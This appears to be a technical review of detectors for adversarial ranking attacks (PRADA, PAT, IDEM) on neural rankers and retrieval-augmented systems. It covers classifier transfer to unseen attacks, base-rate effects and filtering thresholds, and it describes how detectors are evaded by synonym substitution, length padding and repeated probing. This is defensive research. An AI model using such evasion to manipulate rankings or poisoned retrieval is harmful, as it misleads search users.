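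The classifier was more reliable than two readers at detecting obvious damage. People did better than the classifier when the added text was grammatical but out of place. In the PAT paper, people rejected 90% of the passages with an added query, while the classifier rejected 53% of such passages in the EMPRA paper.

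## Training a classifier and testing it on unseen attacks

Spamicity, perplexity and acceptability measure properties that attacks happen to disturb. A supervised detector instead learns from labelled examples to distinguish adversarial documents from originals. On the 2023 benchmark, this works extremely well for attacks represented in the training data but hardly at all for others.

### How the classifier learns

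Chen and colleagues started with RoBERTa, the network behind the acceptability score, and BERT, a similar one. They labelled every original passage 0 and every adversarial passage 1, then trained each network to predict the label.

Suppose the classifier gives passage i a probability p_i of being adversarial, and y_i is the passage's label. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which over N passages is:

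L = −(1/N) × Σ [y_i ln p_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − p_i)]

Only one of the two terms counts for each passage, because the other is multiplied by zero. An adversarial passage adds 4.61 to the sum if the classifier gives it a 0.01 probability of being adversarial, 0.69 at 0.5, and 0.11 at 0.9. Confident mistakes therefore influence training most, and passages the classifier already gets right have very little effect.

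Chen and colleagues trained the classifier with batches of 32 passages and a learning rate of 0.00002. They went through the data eight times when training on a single attack and four times when training on all three. Every 1,000 training steps (2,000 for all three attacks), they tested the classifier on validation passages, and they kept the version with the highest accuracy. For PRADA, this gave them about 23 versions to choose from.

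The validation passages came from the same attack or attacks as the training passages. Validating on PRADA alone would therefore have favoured a version that detected only PRADA well over one that was slightly worse on PRADA but much better on IDEM. This is a sensible way to choose a detector for known attacks, but it does not favour one that also works on unseen attacks.

Each classifier had two versions, one that took only the passage as input and one that also took the query. As with spamicity, the version that uses the query can't score documents in advance, so it has to score up to 1,000 candidates for every search. RoBERTa is also a larger network than MiniLM, the ranker it would protect.

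### Results on familiar attacks

These are the test results for classifiers trained on all three attacks. A classifier flags a passage when it gives a probability above 0.5.

| Classifier | PRADA caught | PAT caught | IDEM caught | Originals flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no query | 90.7% | 99.3% | 92.5% | 4.2% | 95.0% |
| BERT, with query | 90.3% | 99.5% | 97.1% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
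| RoBERTa, no query | 99.6% | 99.9% | 93.6% | 1.6% | 98.0% |
| RoBERTa, with query | 99.7% | 99.9% | 98.1% | 0.5% | 99.4% |

All four are far better than the acceptability score, which was the most accurate of the three scores overall at 73.1%. In a list of 1,000 candidates with one passage from each attack, RoBERTa without the query would usually catch all three and wrongly flag about 16 originals. About one in six of its flags would be correct, compared with one in 120 for acceptability.

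Giving the classifier the query helps most with IDEM, probably because the classifier can then detect that a fluent sentence repeats the query's words. It also reduces false positives in this test. However, almost all of the benchmark's original passages are irrelevant to their queries, and classifiers given the query discard many more relevant passages when they filter a full candidate list.

### Results on unseen attacks

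The next table gives the full results for the 12 single-attack classifiers. Figures in bold are for the attack each classifier was trained on.

| Trained on | Classifier | PRADA caught | PAT caught | IDEM caught | Originals flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | BERT, no query | **92.0%** | 10.8% | 6.1% | 2.3% | 66.6% |
| PRADA | BERT, with query | **92.6%** | 21.4% | 14.9% | 2.4% | 69.9% |
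| PRADA | RoBERTa, no query | **99.8%** | 0.39% | 0.00% | 0.1% | 66.1% |
| PRADA | RoBERTa, with query | **99.8%** | 0.39% | 0.06% | 0.2% | 66.1% |
| PAT | BERT, no query | 3.1% | **99.6%** | 4.1% | 0.8% | 67.3% |
| PAT | BERT, with query | 1.0% | **99.6%** | 15.0% | 0.3% | 69.1% |
| PAT | RoBERTa, no query | 11.6% | **99.9%** | 0.17% | 0.2% | 68.4% |
| PAT | RoBERTa, with query | 10.4% | **99.9%** | 0.20% | 0.2% | 68.2% |
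| IDEM | BERT, no query | 8.5% | 26.6% | **95.7%** | 4.8% | 69.9% |
| IDEM | BERT, with query | 1.2% | 46.1% | **98.3%** | 1.1% | 74.2% |
| IDEM | RoBERTa, no query | 2.2% | 11.7% | **96.1%** | 2.6% | 67.6% |
| IDEM | RoBERTa, with query | 1.4% | 37.4% | **98.6%** | 0.9% | 73.0% |

Every classifier caught at least 92% of the passages from the attack it was trained on, but less than half of those from any other attack. The most extreme case was RoBERTa trained on PRADA without the query, which caught 99.8% of PRADA's passages but only 13 of PAT's 3,338 and none of IDEM's 3,472.

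This classifier is 49.9% accurate on IDEM's passages and their originals because it labels nearly every passage original, and half of them are. Given 1,000 originals and 1,000 IDEM passages, it would flag about two originals and no IDEM passages. Chen and colleagues describe such results as close to random guessing, which would be about as accurate but would flag about 500 of each.

An operator would soon notice a detector that guessed at random, because it would remove half of every candidate list. But a detector that passes every document does no visible harm, so an operator who watched only for complaints or missing results would not know it was missing a new attack.

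The overall accuracies are also easy to misread because they depend on how many attacks the test includes, even if the detector doesn't change. A classifier that catches only the attack it was trained on scores about 67% here because the test has three attacks. With k attacks of equal size, it would score 50% + 50%/k, which is 75% for two attacks and 55% for ten.

Even the low detection rates can overstate what a classifier has learned. The RoBERTa classifier trained on IDEM without the query flagged 2.2% of PRADA's passages, but also 2.8% of the originals they came from. An edited passage shares most of its words with its original, so the classifier probably flagged both for reasons unrelated to the edit.

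All of these results use a threshold of 0.5, at which the classifiers are nearly useless on unseen attacks. A much lower threshold might still separate some attacked passages from originals, for example if a classifier gives originals a probability of about 0.01 and passages from an unseen attack about 0.03. Checking this would require an AUC, which Chen and colleagues don't report. The earlier sections estimated several AUCs by drawing straight lines through a single point on the ROC curve, but that estimate equals the accuracy on an even mix of originals and attacked passages, so it adds no information.

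### Partial transfer from IDEM to PAT

Classifiers trained on IDEM caught between 11.7% and 46.1% of PAT's passages, while those trained on PAT caught between 0.17% and 15.0% of IDEM's. Chen and colleagues suggest that the transfer from IDEM to PAT might come from the similarity of the two attacks and from the quality of IDEM's documents.

Both attacks add text about the query's subject, usually at the start. PAT always adds it there, and IDEM usually did in the IDEM paper when the surrogate closely imitated the victim model. Chen and colleagues followed that paper's instructions for the benchmark's surrogate, but they don't specify which of its three surrogates they used.

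The additions contain many words from the query or closely related words, as an example from the IDEM paper shows. The query was "what age can you wear baby on back in a carrier?" and the target passage gave advice about bonding with a baby. PAT added "about 30 year old babies can carry baby carriers back to age", and one version of IDEM added "Most parents wear infant carriers around age 3, 4, and 5."

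If the classifiers were detecting this overlap, giving them the query should improve the transfer, and it did. BERT caught 46.1% of PAT's passages with the query, up from 26.6% without it, and RoBERTa caught 37.4%, up from 11.7%. They also flagged a smaller share of the original passages.

The overlap could also explain why transfer is so much weaker in the other direction. A classifier trained on PAT can detect its phrases by their broken English, without comparing them with the query. IDEM's sentences are usually grammatical, so a classifier trained on them has to rely on some other sign, which PAT's phrases may share. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

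The position of the added sentences may also help explain the transfer. With the IDEM paper's third surrogate, the attack added few of its sentences at the start of passages, so a researcher could train a classifier on those passages instead. If the classifier still detected PAT's passages, position would not be the main reason for the transfer.

### Possible reasons for the failure

Chen and colleagues found that the classifiers transferred poorly but did not run experiments to find out why. The obvious explanation is that each attack leaves a different trace. The earlier results support this for PRADA, which makes text less predictable without adding keywords, and for IDEM, which adds keywords without making text less predictable.

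This can't be the whole explanation, because PRADA and PAT both produce bad English. An acceptability threshold tuned on PRADA also caught 82.1% of PAT's passages, while RoBERTa trained on PRADA caught 0.39%. This comparison overstates the threshold's advantage, because the threshold also flagged 21% of the originals in that test and RoBERTa flagged only 0.1%. Still, learning to detect bad English from PRADA would have helped RoBERTa catch PAT, but it apparently learned to rely on something else.

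A second possible explanation is that training favours the cue that works best on the training examples, however narrow it is. Bad grammar is a fairly weak cue because many ordinary web passages also contain errors. On PRADA, acceptability was 81.1% accurate and RoBERTa was 99.8% accurate, so RoBERTa must have used a much more reliable cue.

In the passage about bonding, PRADA changed "Carry" to "wear", "or" to "ord", "warmth" to "warm" and "bond" to "bondage". A classifier that learned to detect fragments such as "ord" could identify many of PRADA's passages without learning anything useful about PAT. Once it classified nearly all of the training passages correctly, the loss would be close to zero, and further training would be unlikely to teach it a broader sign.

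This explanation fits the results but is still conjecture, because Chen and colleagues don't report which words their classifiers relied on. One test would be to repair the suspected fragments in PRADA's test passages and leave its other substitutions alone. If the detection rate fell sharply, the classifier was relying on the fragments.

The formula for the loss has no term that represents manipulation in general. A ranking attack raises the victim model's score for a particular query, but none of the classifiers receives that score as input, and half of them don't receive the query either. A classifier that recognised every kind of manipulation could have the same loss on PRADA's training passages as one that recognised only PRADA's odd substitutions.

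It is less certain how much this matters. The acceptability classifier's training had even less to do with manipulation, yet its score carried over to two of the three attacks. A loss that ignores manipulation can still produce a useful general detector if the training examples make the network learn something attacks have in common. It is still an open question whether a loss based on changes in rank would transfer better.

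Finally, the classifiers may partly detect how the benchmark's software processed the text. Only the adversarial passages went through an attack program. If the program consistently changed capitalization, spacing or punctuation, a classifier could identify its output from those changes alone.

The examples printed in the IDEM paper make this plausible. The original passage begins with a capital letter, but PRADA's version begins with lower-case "wear", and PAT's begins with a lower-case phrase that runs into the original text without a full stop. IDEM's sentences have normal capitals and punctuation. The rest of each passage keeps its capitals, and the spacing looks normal. A few examples can't show how common these differences are in the benchmark, so such an artefact remains unconfirmed.

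When each classifier was trained on the attack it was tested on, RoBERTa caught between seven and nine percentage points more of PRADA's passages than BERT did, but at most about one point more of the passages from the other two attacks. RoBERTa distinguishes capital letters and records whether a space comes before a word. One common version of BERT converts everything to lower case, and Chen and colleagues don't say whether they used it. If they did, part of RoBERTa's advantage could come from capitals that were missing from BERT's input, though RoBERTa may also just be better at detecting odd words. Capitals could not explain most of the success if BERT's input was all lower case, because BERT still caught 92% of PRADA's passages.

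Anyone using the benchmark can check this cheaply:

- Count how many originals and how many adversarial passages begin with a lower-case letter, contain double spaces, or have a space before a comma.
- Train a very simple classifier on these counts alone. If it does much better than 50%, the formatting gives the label away.
- Convert both versions of every passage to lower case, standardise the spaces and punctuation, and train the main classifier again. Any fall in accuracy shows how much it depended on the formatting.

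A formatting cue is a poor basis for a detector, because routine cleanup of the page would remove it without changing the wording that deceives the ranker. The cue may still point to a real attack, since an attacker's software might leave the same mark.

### Evidence from detectors of machine-written text

It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the cross-attack test with newer ranking attacks. The concealment tests by Bigdeli and colleagues and in *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning* don't show how well a classifier trained on older attacks would detect newer ones.

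The closest parallel is research on detecting machine-written text. Those detectors also often use RoBERTa, and their developers face a similar problem when someone releases a language model whose output was not in the training data.

Many of the results resemble those of Chen and colleagues. *WaveDetect* (2026) reports that a RoBERTa detector had an average AUC of 0.60 across 11 language models, but 0.44 on one it had not seen. In a second test on successive versions of commercial models, it averaged 0.69 on GPT-4 but 0.31 on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which means it usually rated human writing as more likely to be machine-generated than Gemini's. RoBERTa was a baseline for the paper's own method, so there was no incentive to optimize it, but the variation is large enough to be hard to dismiss.

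*When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (2025) tested two trained detectors, RoBERTa and DeTeCtive, that did well on the standard M4 benchmark. On a new collection of personalised machine-written text, most of their AUCs fell to between 0.4 and 0.6. RoBERTa was close to chance in about 64% of the settings and DeTeCtive in 92%.

*How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) is especially relevant to a classifier trained on all known attacks. It tested RoBERTa on text generated with different sampling settings, the rules by which a language model picks each next word. When trained on text from one setting, RoBERTa made many mistakes on text from others. Training on a mixture of settings raised its accuracy to at least 95% on every setting tested, which appears to solve the problem.

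But when the researchers tested the mixed classifier on news articles, its average accuracy fell to 72%, even though about a tenth of its training texts came from a news collection. They concluded that the classifier had mostly overfitted to the human writing in its training data. A ranking-attack detector trained on MS MARCO's originals could have the same weakness, even against attacks included in its training.

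Unseen sources don't always cause a failure. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) tested two classifiers on text from models absent from their training data:

| Language model | Missed by one classifier | Missed by the other |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 23.25% | 3.42% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.76% | 3.51% |

One classifier missed almost a quarter of GPT-5.2's texts but fewer than one in a hundred of DeepSeek's. The paper attributes this difference to patterns specific to each training set. But its test included no human writing, so a classifier could have achieved a low miss rate by labelling nearly everything machine-written. A low miss rate on one unseen source is therefore weak evidence that a detector generalises.

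The best counterexample comes from *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025). Its detector, a network called ModernBERT, was trained on text from 27 language models in ten subject areas. The detector's AUC was 0.986 on familiar sources and 0.943 on a test set that combined four new subject areas with text from GPT-4, which was not in the training data. The share of pairs of human and machine text that it put in the wrong order rose from 1.4% to 5.7%, but performance fell far more in the ranking experiments.

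Variety is one likely reason, because no single narrow cue can identify the output of 27 models. Three ranking attacks provide far less variety. *Increasing the Robustness of the Fine-tuned Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2025) also found that better-balanced training data, with some text disguised to evade detection, improved AUC by up to 21%.

The parallel is limited because ranking attacks can differ in kind. Language models all generate text by predicting words, so a new one probably has a lot in common with the 27 before it. Among ranking attacks, PRADA replaces words, IDEM inserts a sentence, and a future attack might only rearrange existing sentences. Training a detector on many attacks that add text would not necessarily help it find such an attack.

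### Worst-case performance

Attackers choose their methods, so a detector's average result over several attacks can be misleading. Suppose one detector catches 95%, 95% and 5% of the documents from three attacks, and another catches 60% from each. The first has the higher average, 65%, but an attacker who learns that it usually misses the third attack can get 95% of documents past it.

In *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) distinguish two aims for detectors of hate speech, rumours and extremist material: "generalizability", meaning strong worst-case performance over known and new attacks, and "accuracy", meaning strong average performance. They warn that these aims can conflict, because fitting a detector closely to common attacks may raise its average performance while worsening performance on others.

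For a ranking-attack detector D and a set of attacks A, worst-case performance can be written as:

W(D) = min over a in A of (share of attack a's documents that D catches)

The detector's threshold has to be set in advance so that it flags no more than an agreed share of original documents. Otherwise, a detector could catch every manipulated document by flagging everything.

The survey by Liu and colleagues uses a different definition for ranking models, calling a model robust if its ranking quality on the original test data and on the attacked data differs by no more than a tolerance δ. This works for a ranker that is already known to be good. The gap between known and unseen attacks is not enough to judge a detector, because a detector that missed every manipulated document of both kinds would have a gap of zero.

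Judging by the worst case changes which of the benchmark's detectors looks best. This table compares overall accuracy with the lowest accuracy on any one attack:

| Detector | Overall accuracy | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on IDEM, with query | 74.2% | 50.2% |
| Acceptability tuned on PRADA | 73.0% | 58.1% |
| RoBERTa trained on PRADA, no query | 66.1% | 49.9% |
| RoBERTa trained on all three, no query | 98.0% | 96.1% |

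BERT has a slightly higher overall accuracy than acceptability, but its lowest accuracy is no better than labelling every document original. None of the 12 single-attack classifiers had a lowest accuracy above 56.1%. Acceptability's lowest accuracy, 58.1%, is not good either, and it flags more than a fifth of the original documents as manipulated.

Unlike the other rows, the last row doesn't show how well a classifier detects new attacks, because that classifier was trained on every attack in the test. Its 96.1% is the lowest result on attacks it had already seen. The lowest result over any finite set of attacks is only an upper limit on the true worst case, since testing another attack can only lower that result or leave it unchanged.

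### Leaving one attack out

Chen and colleagues trained classifiers on one attack or on all three, never on two. Their results therefore can't show whether the 98% classifier learned something that adversarial documents have in common or just learned three separate traces. The way to find out is to leave out each attack in turn:

1. Choose one attack and remove all of its documents from the training data.
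2. Remove them from the validation data too, so that they can't influence which version of the classifier to keep or where to set the threshold.
3. Train on the remaining attacks and set the threshold using validation originals, for example so that the classifier flags 0.1% of them.
4. Measure the detection rate on the missing attack and the false-positive rate on test originals.
5. Repeat for every attack, then report all of the detection rates and the lowest one.

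The existing results give a rough idea of what to expect. Suppose an operator ran two single-attack classifiers side by side and flagged any passage that either one flagged. On the third attack, the pair would catch at least as many passages as the better classifier and at most the sum of the two:

| Attack left out | Two RoBERTa classifiers, no query | Two BERT classifiers, with query |
|---|---|---|
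| PRADA | 11.6% to 13.8% | 1.2% to 2.1% |
| PAT | 11.7% to 12.1% | 46.1% to 67.5% |
| IDEM | 0.2% | 15.0% to 29.9% |

A single classifier trained on both attacks could do better than the pair, because it might learn a sign common to both attacks, but it could also do worse. If it only learned a separate sign of each attack, its worst case would be about 0.2% for RoBERTa without the query and 1% to 2% for BERT with the query. Testing this would need no new data.

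Leaving one attack out of the training data is too easy a test if a similar attack stays in. CRAFT, AttChain and the GPT-4 rewrites all use large language models, so training a classifier on two of them exposes it to much the same style as the third. A stricter test leaves out the whole family of similar attacks. Attacks should be grouped into families by what they change and what generated the text, not by which paper introduced them.

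Some newer datasets would make it easy to train a classifier and test it on unseen attacks. *RAGuard* (2026), a different system from Cheng and colleagues' detector of the same name, trained a retrieval model to resist three families of poisoned documents. Each record in its data includes the original passage, the poisoned one and the name of the family. The paper says that tests on subject areas outside the training data are still needed, and it doesn't claim that its model generalises beyond the data used to evaluate it.

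The experiment also needs to control for the amount of training data. Leaving out one of three attacks removes about a third of the adversarial examples, which alone could weaken a classifier. A fair comparison would train a second classifier on all three attacks, with the total number of examples cut to match. The difference in the two classifiers' performance on the omitted attack then shows the effect of not having seen it in training.

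Repeating each training run with different random starting points matters more when testing on unseen attacks than in an ordinary test. Two classifiers can agree on almost every familiar passage but rely on different cues, so their results on an unseen attack may differ widely. Chen and colleagues report only one result for each setting, so the difference between BERT's 3.1% and RoBERTa's 11.6% on PRADA after training on PAT could reflect the networks or just the particular runs.

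The test should report errors on manipulated and unmanipulated documents separately, as Chen and colleagues do, because an average of the two would hide the failure of a detector that passes everything. *GuardRAG* (2026), a defence for systems that retrieve documents and generate answers from them, likewise reports both the share of retrieved poisoned documents that it removed and the share of harmless ones that it removed by mistake.

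An unseen attack may also be one that someone has adapted to evade the detector, sometimes with only small changes. Chai and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing words with synonyms reduced the AUC of a RoBERTa detector of machine-written text from 0.996 to 0.511. A detector that does well in leave-one-out testing could still fail if attackers can submit pages repeatedly and see which ones it removes.

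An attacker who evades the detector still fails if the document no longer ranks highly. *GuardRAG* therefore tests adaptive attacks by measuring how often at least three poisoned documents still reach the top ten retrieved candidates. For a ranking attack, the equivalent measure is the share of all attempted documents that both rise in the ranking and escape detection. If 90% of an adapted attack's documents escape detection but only 5% of those still rise, the attacker succeeds 4.5% of the time, and reporting only the 90% would make the detector look far weaker than it is.

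## Removing flagged documents from a ranked list

RoBERTa trained on all three attacks, without the query as input, detects 97.7% of adversarial documents and wrongly flags only 1.6% of originals. But if three of a query's 1,000 candidates are adversarial, removing every flagged document also discards about 16 originals, so only about one in six flagged documents is adversarial.

### Base rates

The share of flags that are right is the detector's precision. It depends on the detection rate (TPR), the false-positive rate (FPR) and the base rate π, which is the share of candidates that are adversarial:

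precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Comparing right flags with wrong ones gives a simpler form:

right flags / wrong flags = π/(1 − π) × TPR/FPR

In the example, the ratio of correct to incorrect flags is 3/997 × 97.7/1.6, or about 18 correct flags for every 100 incorrect ones. For half of the flags to be correct, the detection rate would have to be 332 times the false-positive rate. At the current detection rate, that would mean wrongly flagging about three originals per list instead of 16.

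Three adversarial candidates per query is also a high base rate. If only one query in 100 had a single adversarial candidate, about one flag in 1,600 would be correct.

When attacks are rare, a low false-positive rate matters more than a high detection rate. *HALLMARK* (2026) gives an example from another field, the use of language models to check citations. If 2% of citations are bad, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags are correct. Models that flagged more citations caught at least 89% of the bad ones, but fewer than 3% of their flags were correct.

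An operator therefore can't expect a detector's precision on a benchmark to hold in a search engine. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) measured how large this mistake can be, using a program that looked for economic announcements in the movements of futures prices. On two sets of dates, most or all of which had a real announcement, 91% and 100% of its detections were correct. On a third set, only 18.3% were correct, because only about one date in ten had an announcement. The formula predicted 17.7%, while averaging the first two results would have predicted 95.5%.

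The formula works only if the detection and false-positive rates stay the same in the new setting. They may change in a ranked list, because it contains relevant documents and almost none of the benchmark's original documents are relevant.

### What filtering did to the rankings

Chen and colleagues tested the detectors on full candidate lists for their 3,489 test queries. In each list, up to three adversarial passages, one from each attack, replaced their originals. A detector discarded every candidate it flagged, and MiniLM ranked the rest. For the classifiers, they used the versions trained on all three attacks.

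The attacks lowered MRR@10 from 0.3919 to 0.3599. The table shows the results after filtering. Each detector's first threshold comes from the point-wise test, and its second was retuned for ranking quality.

| Detector | Threshold | Originals removed | Adversarial removed | MRR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spamicity | 0.16 | 30.3% | 46.9% | 0.1215 |
| Spamicity | 0.66 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.3593 |
| Perplexity | 44.0 | 26.2% | 49.3% | 0.2734 |
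| Perplexity | 472.0 | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3599 |
| Acceptability | 0.67 | 26.4% | 72.4% | 0.3040 |
| Acceptability | 0.06 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3599 |
| BERT, no query | 0.50 | 4.3% | 94.2% | 0.3793 |
| BERT, no query | 0.99 | 2.2% | 90.8% | 0.3856 |
| BERT, with query | 0.50 | 2.0% | 95.7% | 0.2803 |
| BERT, with query | 0.99 | 1.0% | 94.0% | 0.3345 |
| RoBERTa, no query | 0.50 | 1.6% | 97.7% | 0.3836 |
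| RoBERTa, no query | 0.99 | 1.2% | 96.8% | 0.3852 |
| RoBERTa, with query | 0.50 | 0.8% | 99.2% | 0.3447 |
| RoBERTa, with query | 0.99 | 0.5% | 98.9% | 0.3561 |

Filtering with the three untrained scores at their point-wise thresholds harmed the ranking far more than the attacks did. Filtering by spamicity reduced MRR@10 to less than a third of its original value.

Retuning stopped the damage by making these filters remove almost nothing. At a threshold of 0.66, the spamicity filter was 99.7% accurate and removed none of the adversarial passages. A filter that never removes anything would be just as accurate, since about 997 in every 1,000 candidates are originals.

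Only the classifiers that didn't see the query improved the attacked rankings. At a threshold of 0.99, BERT restored 0.0257 of the 0.0320 lost to the attacks, or about 80%, which is essentially the same as RoBERTa's 79%. BERT did slightly better at this threshold than at 0.50 even though it caught fewer attacks, because it also removed about half as many originals.

This recovery is probably close to the best case. The classifiers had been trained on all three attacks in the test, whereas classifiers trained on only one attack missed most passages from the others. The thresholds were retuned on validation lists with the same attacks at the same high base rate. The test also covered only re-ranking, so some of the damage the filters repaired might never occur in a complete search system.

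MRR@10 also doesn't capture some effects of an attack. If the relevant passage ranks first and an adversarial one ranks second, the score doesn't change, although the user sees the adversarial passage. To measure this, an operator could count how many of the top ten places adversarial documents take. MRR@10 also leaves out some of the harm from filtering. Most MS MARCO queries have only one passage marked as relevant, so removing another good answer that nobody marked doesn't lower the score.

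### Lists that nobody has attacked

Most queries on a real search engine may have no adversarial candidates, so a filter's effect on untouched lists could matter more than its effect on attacked ones. Chen and colleagues don't report the effect on untouched lists, but their results allow a rough estimate. BERT without the query removes most of the attacks, so suppose its MRR@10 is about 0.3856 whether or not a list has been attacked. The filter would then lower MRR@10 by 0.0063 on an untouched list and raise it by 0.0257 on an attacked one. About one list in five would have to contain three such attacks before the filter improved the average. The true proportion is probably somewhat lower, because some of the 0.0063 loss comes from attacks that BERT missed, and untouched lists have none.

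A test should therefore include both kinds of list. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) did this for a filter protecting systems that generate answers from retrieved documents. It reports steady ranking quality on both clean and poisoned collections.

Filtering helps much more when manipulation is common. In *Efficient and Effective Spam Filtering and Re-ranking for Large Web Datasets*, Cormack, Smucker and Clarke (2010) studied about 500 million English web pages from 2009. In their samples of top-ten results, between 46% and 81% of the pages were spam, depending on the queries and the part of the collection. Removing the most suspicious 70% of pages gave the best results for the full English collection. That filter raised the estimated share of relevant pages in a simple search method's top ten from 8% to 44%.

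Their filter could remove this much because its mistakes were usually harmless. The non-spam pages it removed were often useless anyway, since it separated relevant pages from irrelevant ones with an AUC of 0.93, almost as well as it separated spam from other pages (0.95). For a search system that returned only Wikipedia pages, the filter slightly lowered estimated precision, from 0.352 to 0.340.

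### Why the query makes a filter worse

Giving RoBERTa the query improved every ordinary measure of detection. At a threshold of 0.50, its accuracy rose from 98.4% to 99.2%, it caught more attacks, and it removed half as many originals. With three adversarial documents in 1,000 candidates, about 27% of the documents it flagged would be adversarial, compared with 16% without the query. Yet removing the documents it flagged gave an MRR@10 of only 0.3447, worse than leaving the attacked lists alone.

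The number of originals a filter removes is less important than which ones it removes. Chen and colleagues counted the relevant passages that each detector discarded per query. Because most queries have one relevant passage, these counts are close to percentages, though the true shares are a little higher because BM25 doesn't find every relevant passage. These are the results at the point-wise thresholds:

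| Detector | All originals removed | Relevant passages removed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | 26.4% | 26% | 1.0 |
| Perplexity | 26.2% | 31% | 1.2 |
| BERT, no query | 4.3% | 5% | 1.2 |
| RoBERTa, no query | 1.6% | 2% | 1.3 |
| Spamicity | 30.3% | 74% | 2.4 |
| BERT, with query | 2.0% | 29% | 15 |
| RoBERTa, with query | 0.8% | 13% | 16 |

The classifiers that see the query are about 15 times as likely to remove a relevant passage as they are to remove an original passage overall. For the classifiers that don't see the query, the difference is so small that it could be mostly due to rounding.

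These losses explain most of the change in MRR@10. A filter that removed every attack but lost 13% of relevant passages at random would score about 0.3919 × 0.87 = 0.341, close to the 0.3447 scored by RoBERTa with the query. The same calculation gives 0.278 for BERT with the query, which scored 0.2803.

Removing adversarial passages can't make up for losing relevant ones, because most adversarial passages in the test did little harm. Each query had an average of about 2.9 adversarial passages, but only about 0.4 ranked above the relevant passage.

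Chen and colleagues argue that a classifier trained with the query starts to behave like a relevance model. Suppose the query is "how long do cats sleep" and the original passage is about cat food. The adversarial version adds a sentence saying that cats sleep for many hours. A classifier given the query can tell them apart by which one matches the query better. But the passage "Cats sleep for 12 to 16 hours a day" matches better still, and the training data contained almost no such passages labelled as originals.

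The false-positive rates support this explanation. The benchmark's originals all came from rank 51 or below, while the full lists also include the top 50. RoBERTa's rate without the query was 1.6% in both tests. With the query, it rose from 0.5% on the benchmark to 0.8% on the full lists. The top 50 make up only about 5% of a list, so the classifier would have to flag roughly 6% of them to cause this increase. For BERT with the query, the same calculation gives about 15%. These estimates are rough because the published rates are rounded, but they suggest that false positives are concentrated near the top of the list, where they do the most harm.

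Chen and colleagues recommend training without the query. Another option, which they didn't test, would be to add relevant passages to the originals in the training data, using MS MARCO's relevance labels. The training data should also include attacked versions of some of these passages, or the classifier might learn that a very relevant passage is always safe.

### Does spamicity have the same problem?

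Spamicity discards 74% of relevant passages, compared with 30% of all originals. It isn't trained on the benchmark, so the benchmark's training data can't be the cause. But Liu and colleagues' description of the code suggests that the score counts the query's words, which would cause a similar problem.

The list-wise results support the same conclusion. Spamicity has a higher false-positive rate on full lists (30.3%) than on the benchmark's originals (28.5%), as do the classifiers that see the query. For its rate to rise that much, spamicity would have to flag roughly two-thirds of the top 50, which is close to the rate at which it flags relevant passages.

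Another explanation is that relevant passages repeat the unusual words of their subject more than other passages do, which would raise even a score that ignored the query. Scoring the same passage with two different queries is one way to check. If the score changes, the code uses the query.

### Choosing a threshold

The operator should choose the threshold on full candidate lists, because tuning it on an equal mix of original and manipulated documents assumes that removing an original is no more likely than missing an attack. Chen and colleagues tried thresholds in steps of 0.01, and 0.99 worked best for all four classifiers. Since 0.99 was the last step below 1, a higher threshold might have worked better.

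The classifiers were trained on equal numbers of original and adversarial passages, so their probabilities reflect a base rate of 50%. If only three in 1,000 documents are adversarial, a passage with a predicted probability of 0.99 is still probably an original. That probability means odds of 99 to 1, which the operator has to multiply by 3/997 to correct for the lower base rate. The result is odds of 0.30, or a 23% probability that the passage is adversarial.

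The best threshold also depends on the cost of each mistake. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, apply a standard rule to filters for retrieved documents. Let p be the corrected probability that a document is adversarial and ρ the cost of missing an attack divided by the cost of removing an original. Passing the document has an expected cost of p × ρ, and removing it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Removal is cheaper when:

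p ≥ 1 / (1 + ρ)

If missing an attack and removing an original document are equally bad, the threshold for removal is a probability of 0.5 after the base-rate correction, which corresponds to a raw classifier score of 0.997. The score threshold falls to 0.985 if missing an attack is five times as bad as removing an original, and rises to 0.9994 if the reverse is true.

Such precise thresholds are only a starting point, because they assume that the classifier's probabilities are right. Kumar and Sahaym report that this assumption fails in their tests. The rule also treats all wrongly removed originals as equally harmful losses, although losing a query's only good answer is far worse than losing the passage at rank 900. The operator still has to test several thresholds and measure the resulting rankings.

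A preset threshold can also miss most adversarial documents while the detector's AUC stays high. When Kumar and Sahaym padded adversarial medical documents with shuffled words to match the length of ordinary ones, their classifier still had an AUC of 0.953. But at the threshold they had set, it missed 98.6% of the adversarial documents. A threshold that flagged 5% of clean documents would have missed only 32.1%. The padding had lowered the adversarial documents' scores, but most still scored higher than most clean ones.

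AUC can't show whether a particular threshold works. In one study, a filter with a threshold meant to flag 1% of clean documents flagged 10.3%. The study used only 40 questions per test and its own classifier, so the exact figures may not apply to other detectors. It also found that 12 of 21 published evaluations of similar defences gave no false-positive rate at the threshold in use.

### Removing, demoting or reviewing

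An operator can demote a flagged document, moving it down the list instead of removing it, which does less harm if the flag is wrong. Suppose a filter wrongly flags the only relevant document, which is ranked first. Removing it reduces the query's reciprocal rank from 1 to 0, while moving it down four places reduces it to 0.2. If the first document is adversarial and the relevant one is second, both actions move the relevant document to first place. Demotion leaves the adversarial document in fifth place, where the user can still find it, but MRR@10 doesn't penalize this.

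Cormack and colleagues tested demotion with a separate spam threshold for each position in the results, so a page too suspicious for first place might still appear further down. They learned the thresholds from other queries. On average, the estimated share of relevant pages in the top 30 rose from 25.7% to 39.5%.

For three search systems, they also report estimated precision in the top ten after both treatments:

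| System | No filter | Demotion | Removing the worst half of the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| yhooumd09BGM | 0.404 | 0.472 | 0.482 |
| uvamrftop | 0.410 | 0.486 | 0.490 |
| twJ48rsU | 0.238 | 0.280 | 0.330 |

Removal did slightly better than demotion for two of the systems and clearly better for the third. Caution was less useful because the results contained so much spam. Demotion should have more of an advantage when nearly all flags are wrong, but Chen and colleagues tested only removal.

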